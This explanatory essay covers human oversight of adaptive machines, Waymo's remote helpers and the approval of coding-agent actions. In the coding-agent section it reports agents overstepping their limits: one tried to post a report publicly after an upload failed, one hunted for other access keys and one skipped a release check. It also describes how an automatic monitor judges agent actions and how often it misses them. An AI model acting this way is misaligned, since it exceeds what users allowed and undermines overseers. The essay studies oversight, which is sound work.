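|---|---|---|
| Baler | Steering angle: level b, previously c | Compare with the level that each variant demands |
| Driver | "Steering sensor dirty. Clean it to restore automatic steering." | Decide whether to stop and clean it now |

The baler needs an explicit integrity level because it could not safely derive one from the word "dirty". The advice about cleaning is useful only to the driver, who can manage without the level.

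The system that explains a change to the driver may not be the one that changed. *In Terms of Explainability* separates the two in its definition, so a smart-home app can explain the behaviour of a coffee machine. In its example, a man gives up on ordering coffee at the machine and later gets a notification on his phone. A terminal in the tractor's cab would similarly have to explain faults in both the tractor and the baler, and translate two manufacturers' codes before the driver had to act.

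Some partner machines will send no explanation. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the paper that proposed the MAB-EX loop, suggests that cooperating systems may have to work out reasons by observing each other's behaviour. A baler could detect that an older tractor turns less sharply than commanded. Mud, worn parts or a slope could each cause this, so the baler should demand less of the steering without assuming a particular cause.

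### From research projects to working machines

Trapp reported in 2015 that the certificates had worked in several projects with industry. Fraunhofer IESE now presents the method as a way for systems to negotiate whether, and in which configuration, they can cooperate safely. *Overture*, the opening of the institute's guide for practitioners, says the approach has so far been available mainly through scientific publications. The robot arm in the institute's *A Worked Example* comes from a research project. These reports are evidence that engineers can build such certificates, but they don't show whether the certificates reduce accidents on farms or in factories.

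Explanations that give reasons are at an earlier stage. Akbari and Drechsler note that Fey and colleagues' account included no experimental evaluation, and they call for comparisons of how long different methods take, how large their explanations are and how much users trust them. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 publications, and only 24 met their definition of self-explanation. They allow for machines as recipients of explanations, but treat people as the usual recipients.

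Safety rules are another obstacle. According to Trapp, the general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, prohibited software from reconfiguring itself while running, and under safety standards engineers were expected to know every operating mode of every cooperating system in advance. Trapp estimated that certificates were the run-time method most likely to be accepted, because experts do nearly all the assessment beforehand, but no authority had yet dealt with such methods in practice.

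The same feature makes certificates unsuitable for machines that learn freely. If a baler learned its own way of choosing speeds, experts would have no complete list of configurations to assess. For more flexible systems, Trapp suggests giving the machine a safety case as well. After each adaptation, the machine would repeat the tests that support the safety case. If they failed and no other argument supported the change, the machine would undo it. Trapp expects authorities to be less willing to accept this, because the machine would take over part of the experts' work.

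## Remote helpers for driverless cars: answering questions instead of driving

Engineers list in advance every way a tractor and a baler can adapt to each other, but city streets present situations that nobody has listed, such as a row of cones that might close either of two lanes. In such a situation, a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sends a question to a person in a remote office. The person replies with a fact or a suggestion, and the car does the driving. Each question takes so little time that a small staff can support thousands of cars, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and somebody has to be free to answer.

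### A question about traffic cones

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car contacts a helper to confirm which lane they close. The helper can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The helper can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path.

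The car may reject or delay what the helper proposes. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat investigating remote assistance, Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car may also ask for a second opinion when it is confident enough to proceed without one. It keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the vast majority of requests are resolved before a helper answers. After helping a car, the helper returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car.

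The car adapts its speed, lane and path to the road, and Waymo changes the driving software through updates to the whole fleet. In each intervention, a helper can answer a question, request a lane or propose a path. These are much narrower instructions than a play for a team of drones. The helper sees the video and the 3D picture. An answer takes seconds on average, too long to prevent a collision, so the car has to brake and swerve without help.

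Being able to reject a helper's advice protects the car only when it can check that advice. It can compare a proposed path with its own view of a cyclist, but it has much less to go on when it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

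### Driving from a distance and watching from the driver's seat

Delay matters far more for a remote driver, who steers and brakes over a network, than for a helper. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the car has travelled 7 metres by the time the remote driver sees each frame, and the steering command then needs time to travel back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A helper identifying a closed lane can tolerate that delay because the closure won't change in that time.

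Tesla says in its letter to Markey that staff may take direct control of a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has a tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper can use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

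Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, questions how much this distinction matters. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that the helpers are drivers in a very real sense, even if they are not full remote operators. Waymo replies that they never steer, and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its practices consistent with an industry standard for remote assistance. Both can be right, since the helper in the school-bus case did not steer the car but gave a wrong answer that contributed to an illegal manoeuvre.

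Many cars on sale today steer and brake while a driver in the seat watches and steps in when necessary. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested how well people do this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on the two experiments that produced crashes.

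In those two experiments, 76 people supervised a car for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which worked almost perfectly. The researchers had told participants that it might not react to objects in the lane. The car in front then swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

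Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, for the 30 who had to hold the wheel, their hands on it. Crash rates were similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel, and whether the object was the bag or the inflatable car. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All of them reported high trust in it, but they gave this rating after the crash, so it may partly have been a way of explaining what happened.

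The drivers saw the object but did not realise in time that they had to act. A Waymo helper does not face this problem, because a request makes the need for action clear, but the car must first detect that need.

### How many cars one person can help

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times:

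fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it. If each robot can work alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle four robots, helping the other three while the first works alone.

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, and each asks one 30-second question every five hours. Between questions a car manages alone for 17,970 seconds, so the fan-out is 17,970 ÷ 30 + 1 = 600. Now suppose that a storm or a power cut multiplies the questions by twenty:

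| | Ordinary day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Each car asks a question | Every 5 hours | Every 15 minutes |
| Questions per hour | 600 | 12,000 |
| Cars per helper | 600 | 30 |
| Helpers kept busy | 5 | 100 |

If only 70 helpers are on duty, they can answer 8,400 questions an hour. The queue levels off at about 900 cars, each waiting a little over six minutes, because a waiting car sends no new questions. The delay does no harm if the cars can keep driving, but if they have to stop, nearly a third of the fleet is standing in the road.

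Even on an ordinary day, five helpers would be too few, because questions arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. Call centres allow for this with a formula from queueing theory called Erlang C, which estimates the staff needed to keep waits short. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate, made this way, that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But if 147,000 cars asked for help at once in an emergency, there would be nearly eight requests per operator, even with all 19,072 at work.

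The estimate fails in an emergency because the requests share a cause and so can arrive together. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops methods for staffing remote support centres when requests arrive in batches, and examines the tradeoff between staff numbers and the cars' safety. Helpers can also work on several requests in parallel. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found this feasible within limits, but its participants were alert and rested.

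Crandall and colleagues' formula also assumes that one robot's performance does not affect another's. This assumption fails for cars on the same street, because a stopped car blocks the one behind it, which may then need help as well.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that helpers fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

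The cars coped fairly well at first. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later city hearing that their requests increasingly overloaded the helpers as the cars met more dark junctions towards evening. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs this exchange from the messages.

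*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo told a state commission that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. The queue therefore also delayed the dispatchers, who knew which cars were in the way.

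Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, but the figures it did release suggest that the timing mattered more than the total. If the cars had asked about all 7,000 signals and each question had taken 30 seconds, 70 helpers could have answered them all in 50 minutes. A backlog means that the requests bunched together, took much longer than 30 seconds, or reached fewer than 70 people. All three are plausible. Waymo sends a request only to a helper certified for that type of question, and the same staff were supporting cars in other cities. A late answer may also have been useless, because traffic at a four-way stop changes every few seconds and the car might have had to ask again.

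Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request concerns a single car and goes to whichever helper is available.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that cars idled at the dark signals while they waited for an answer, which was the more basic weakness. Waymo describes its helpers as advisers, and for most questions the car can proceed before they reply. At the signals, however, the wait put the helper in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but on 20 December the helpers were still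 connected but busy.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

The main change reduces the number of questions instead of adding helpers. This is probably the better remedy, since a company can hardly keep 95 spare helpers waiting for a rare event. In the example above, halving the surge would bring it within the capacity of 70. The drawback is that nobody double-checks some crossings on a night when junctions are unusually dangerous. But that check may add little if a helper has just confirmed a hundred similar crossings and has stopped examining them closely.

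Critics wanted more than a software update, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman said regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Both comments appear in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), along with a statement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles that it was drafting standards for remote drivers. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so cars would need remote help more often and have fewer ways to request it.

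### What Waymo told the Senate

Waymo's staffing figures come from its *Advice, not control* and the letter to Markey, both dated 17 February 2026. About 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police. The typical one-way network delay was 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. On average, helpers answered a car's request in "a matter of seconds".

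Waymo withheld the number of requests as a trade secret. It also argued that the number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because most requests need no answer and the rate per mile has fallen. The staffing figures set a rough upper limit on the rate of answered questions. Seventy people who did nothing but answer 30-second questions could handle one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. The true rate must be lower, since helpers also have other duties and idle time, but the figures do not show by how much.

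The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it questioned had refused to say how often helpers intervene. It objected that Waymo was the only company using helpers overseas, and that they needed only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that these overseas helpers learn American road rules, pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. Markey's office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for helpers' location, qualifications and network delay, and impose reporting requirements.

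The reporting requirements are likely to matter most. Waymo's American and overseas network delays differ by a tenth of a second, while the stops in San Francisco lasted minutes. An average response time would not reveal such an evening. If helpers answered 100,000 requests in 10 seconds each and another 1,000 in five minutes each, the average would be only 13 seconds. To judge whether a company has enough helpers, a regulator would need the longest waits during surges and a record of what the cars did while they waited.

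### Closed freeway lanes and questions that may never have come

Although the cars in San Francisco sent more questions than people could answer, those on freeways in 2026 may have sent too few. Waymo began freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars to correct their software, and resumed the rides in July.

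In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

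The best public evidence of why the cars behaved as they did is the recall filing after the May incidents, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. News reports on the November incidents do not establish whether either problem recurred or whether any of the cars requested help.

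The two causes would call for different remedies. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has no reason to request help. Waymo's helpers would not have noticed the zone either, because they watch only cars that have sent a request. People on the scene sometimes did notice. CBS News reports that in one incident in May, a passenger saw the construction signs and lights as the car drove through the zone, and police chased it. A car that recognises the cones but swerves between them to avoid a truck could in principle request help, but at 65 mph it would travel 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. A helper could have prevented this kind of error only if the car had sent its request well before it reached the cones.

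A helper would have had a better chance on Interstate 280, where patrol vehicles were holding traffic back to clear debris and several officers had to block the car before it stayed behind them. A person watching the video would probably have understood the situation within seconds. But the highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, and the tools Waymo has described let a helper respond when a car requests help, but not interrupt a car that is making a mistake without requesting it.

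The company can also intervene in many cars at once. During the power cut it directed its cars in San Francisco to pull over, and in May and November it removed freeways from the roads its cars may use. These changes to the permitted range came after several cars had already made the same mistake. A fleet-wide warning system might act sooner. If one car entered a closure and the others were some minutes behind, its position and video could alert a person, who could close that stretch of road to the rest. No car would have to recognise its own error, but something would still have to detect that the first car was in the wrong place.

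The DMV will reconsider the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Adding helpers would not meet this condition, because it concerns the cars' own abilities. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions and let the police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Waymo points to its overall safety record, which it described in its letter to Markey as 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it does not count a blocked fire engine or a drive through a work zone that injures nobody.

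In the meantime, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. They can intervene without waiting for the car to request help, but like the drivers on Volvo's test track, they have to notice when to step in.

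## Approving what coding agents do: single actions, plans or only exceptions

The specialists in Waymo's test cars have to notice when to step in. Developers who supervise a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, can avoid this problem by having the agent ask before every step, whether it is reading or editing a file, running a command or checking the results. This can produce hundreds of requests a day. Data from 2026 suggest that people approve nearly all of these requests, often without reading them closely, and that they are much more willing to send back a plan than to reject a single action.

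### A plan that changes when a step fails

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why the news site has become slow and report to the team. The agent plans to time each page, fix the slowest database query, run the site's tests and upload a report to an internal drive. After each step it reads the result and decides what to do next, in a loop much like MAPE-K. If the tests fail, it may edit a second file that was not in the plan.

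Now suppose the drive rejects the upload. This happened to an agent inside Anthropic, which makes the widely used coding agent Claude Code. The agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from its incident log. One agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other access keys. Another failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped it.

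In each case the agent kept the developer's goal and adapted the means. A developer who had approved the original plan would not have seen the dangerous step, because the agent added it later. Developers can choose among four arrangements, and each has a different weakness:

| Arrangement | What the developer does | If the developer does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Accepts or rejects every command | The agent waits | Attention fades over many requests |
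| Approve a plan | Accepts, rejects or corrects the plan before work starts | The agent waits, then works through the approved plan | The agent may add steps later |
| Automatic check | Sets the rules and handles what the check cannot resolve | Routine actions go ahead and risky ones do not | The check may misjudge what the developer wanted |
| Watch and interrupt | Reads the agent's progress and stops it if necessary | The agent carries on | A harmful command may finish first |

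The agent adapts its plan and its choice of commands. In one step, a person can approve a command, accept or reject a plan, change the permission rules, or interrupt. The person can see the proposed command, a running account of the work and, afterwards, a diff (the old and new code side by side). An agent that has asked for approval waits for an answer, but one that works without asking leaves the person much less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn, the agent's work between two messages from the user, lasts about 45 seconds. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each message sets off about ten actions on average, so someone watching may have only a few seconds for each.

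### How the automatic check decides

Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, sorts actions into three groups. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later in version control. A second language model checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

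The model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

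The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not use them to cause a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already given permission. Including the agent's messages and the results of its actions also made the check worse at catching overreach. Although the operator at the water plant needed an explanation to judge a change, this check works better without one. This suggests that people who approve an agent's commands should also compare each command with what they asked for before they read the agent's reasons.

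When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Otherwise, the user hears about a block only if the agent decides to ask.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a bad sign. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

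The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
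| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review everything, in addition to using the check, would have raised the number of commands stopped in this study from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

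Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed level. The testers' decline fits Bainbridge's argument that people cannot keep watching closely when little happens. Fatigue may not be the only cause, though, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

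### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it advertises that business customers who use the mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for a slightly favourable choice of commands to explain.

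The setting may matter more. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and some may have approved a dangerous command because they correctly assumed it could do no harm there. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know which files matter. But they also have deadlines and may have approved the same kind of command many times before.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This weakens the objection that the experiment was artificial. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model judged how serious the harm was.

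Catch rates need to be read alongside false-alarm rates, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in the experiment, so even a rough comparison has to borrow figures from elsewhere. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. With the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the check would stop about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who caught dangerous commands as often as the testers did, and rejected 3 per cent of the rest as ordinary users do, would stop one or two dangerous actions and 300 harmless ones. The check does better on both counts in this example, although many of the person's 300 rejections might be sensible choices about the work rather than false alarms.

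A more basic limit is that the experiment measured whether people recognise clearly dangerous commands, while the check is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the command as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Developers are better placed than any check to judge what they meant, but testers in an artificial project had few intentions of their own to compare with the command. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

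The automatic check adds protection for the many developers who were already not reviewing every action. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

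Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which shows that they engage with plans but not that they notice harmful steps. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, so rejecting a plan is often part of designing the software. To test whether users also notice danger, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

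### What developers do in their own projects

As users gain experience with a coding agent, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic found in February 2026 that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the work, which is human-on-the-loop control.

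The figures fit this conclusion but don't establish that monitoring replaces the protection that approval provides. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. That may be reasonable when most turns are short and go well. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Preventing harm is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

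The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval for an action. Asking a developer to choose between approaches makes better use of their knowledge than asking them to approve a command, but the agent does this only when it detects that it is unsure.

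Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, from reading secret files to contacting outside services. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an action can do harm that never appears in the code. For example, if an agent reads a password and sends it elsewhere, the finished program may show no sign of it.

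Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Warning developers about incidents therefore seems unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

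The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Approving a familiar action without studying it is often sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They also found that how much freedom developers gave an agent depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained 2 per cent. An organisation that lets individuals set permissions may therefore get strict control from one developer and almost none from another on the same system.

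Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*; 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent at work, whereas 57 per cent of respondents to the later survey said they watched its output and intervened when needed. The interviewed developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which may explain the difference.

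Several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and judged the result partly by the plan. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent that adapts can depart from the plan, as it did when the upload failed. Reviewing the finished code catches some departures, but each correction adds more work. Developers felt they had to reread everything after asking for a fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too.

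### When more requests make a system less safe

A cautious organisation might respond by requiring approval for more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a model in which this can backfire. A program gives every action a risk score, lets those with low scores run, and sends the rest to a person. The person is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets steadily worse:

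reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of the request − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

If C is 25, the person stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request. At the 50th request, the chance of stopping one is 50 per cent, and from the 65th onwards it is 20 per cent.

As an illustration, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day and ten are dangerous. The program's scores are useful but imperfect, so the riskiest 25 actions include six of the ten, and the riskiest 50 include nine. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the requests, the results are:

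| Requests to the person | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Asking a person to approve every action lets through twice as many dangerous actions as asking about half of them. With 25 requests, the person makes no mistakes, but the program lets four dangerous actions run without asking. With 100, the program asks about every dangerous action, but the person is too tired to stop many of them. The person answers every request but makes more mistakes as the requests increase, whereas requests to Waymo's helpers during the power cut waited too long for an answer.

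Turan ran the model on 125 actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. With C at 25, the best policy was to send 64 per cent of actions to the person. That policy let through 42 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 57 per cent when the person saw every action. With C at 50, the best policy was to send 72 per cent. So many dangerous actions got through in every case because the scoring program scored these hard examples poorly.

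This is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and calculated the consequences. The result shows that a best rate of requests can exist, but not what that rate is for any real team. The simulated reviewer also never recovers after a break. What counts as dangerous is open to dispute too. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the actions. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe.

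The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start, but Anthropic's testers were not. Suppose the person in the illustration stops 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. The number stopped is then 1.0 with 25 requests, 1.5 with 50 and 1.1 with 100. Fifty is still best, but at least eight of the ten dangerous actions go ahead under each policy. An organisation with reviewers like these gains more from a better automatic check, or from making mistakes easy to reverse, than from finding the ideal number of requests.

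### Undoing a mistake instead of approving every step

Approval in advance is valuable when a mistake would be permanent. It matters much less when a developer can restore the old version of a file in a minute. Suppose one in 500 of an agent's reversible actions is wrong, and each mistake takes ten minutes to find and undo. If reading each request takes five seconds, approving all 500 takes about 42 minutes. A perfect reviewer would save only ten minutes of repair work, and one who caught 14 per cent of mistakes would save less than a minute and a half on average.

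Approving individual actions is more practical when only irreversible ones need approval, because these appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share applied here, four of 500 actions would need approval, and a developer who studied each for two minutes would spend eight minutes in total. The estimate is rough because a language model judged each action, often without information about the customer's wider system.

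Undo can replace approval only if the system can reverse all of an action's effects and somebody notices the mistake before much other work depends on it. Version control can restore a file but cannot withdraw a report already posted on a public website. Some commands also remove the means of recovery, for example by discarding edits not yet saved in version control. Anthropic's automatic check now receives information about whether a project contains such edits before it evaluates one of these commands. Mistakes may also go unnoticed, since only 20 per cent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest may know how to restore their code without knowing what else they need to fix.

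Wu and colleagues recommend allowing low-risk actions, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely. In the news-site example, the agent could edit the project's files freely, would have to ask before changing the live database, and could never publish company data. The ban on publishing company data would have stopped the agent that tried to publish its report, whatever plan the developer had approved. Wu and colleagues also suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. This would address the most common reason developers gave for stepping in, that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Sixty-five per cent gave this reason, while only 34 per cent said they stepped in because of risky commands.

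Developers seem to want this kind of selective contact. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 21 experienced users of coding agents when an agent should check in. Eleven preferred key milestones, and two wanted to hear only about something risky or unexpected. The group is small, but *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people, 81 per cent of whom preferred checkpoints during the work to a single confirmation at the end. A milestone check after the tests and before the upload would let the developer compare the plan with what the agent had done so far.

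Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer. It considers the size and risk of a change, along with the developer's earlier approvals and rejections. It becomes more cautious with a file after three rejected changes to it, and less cautious after five approved ones. In a test with simulated developers, it made all four checks that a cautious developer wanted, plus two unnecessary ones. It also made four checks for a permissive developer who wanted none.

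Learning from approvals is risky if people approve by habit. In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer checks. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests, so the typical user would pass that threshold, even if they had stopped reading the requests. An agent that learned from planted errors, or from mistakes developers later had to undo, would have better evidence of when it could safely ask less often.

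### Getting people to look before they approve

Even when an agent asks for few approvals, the person has to understand each request. A raw command may not show which files it will affect. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview the effects, and one of their findings offers some support. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and two other types of sensitive action without close review. The diffs may have given them something definite to check, or they may have been more careful people.

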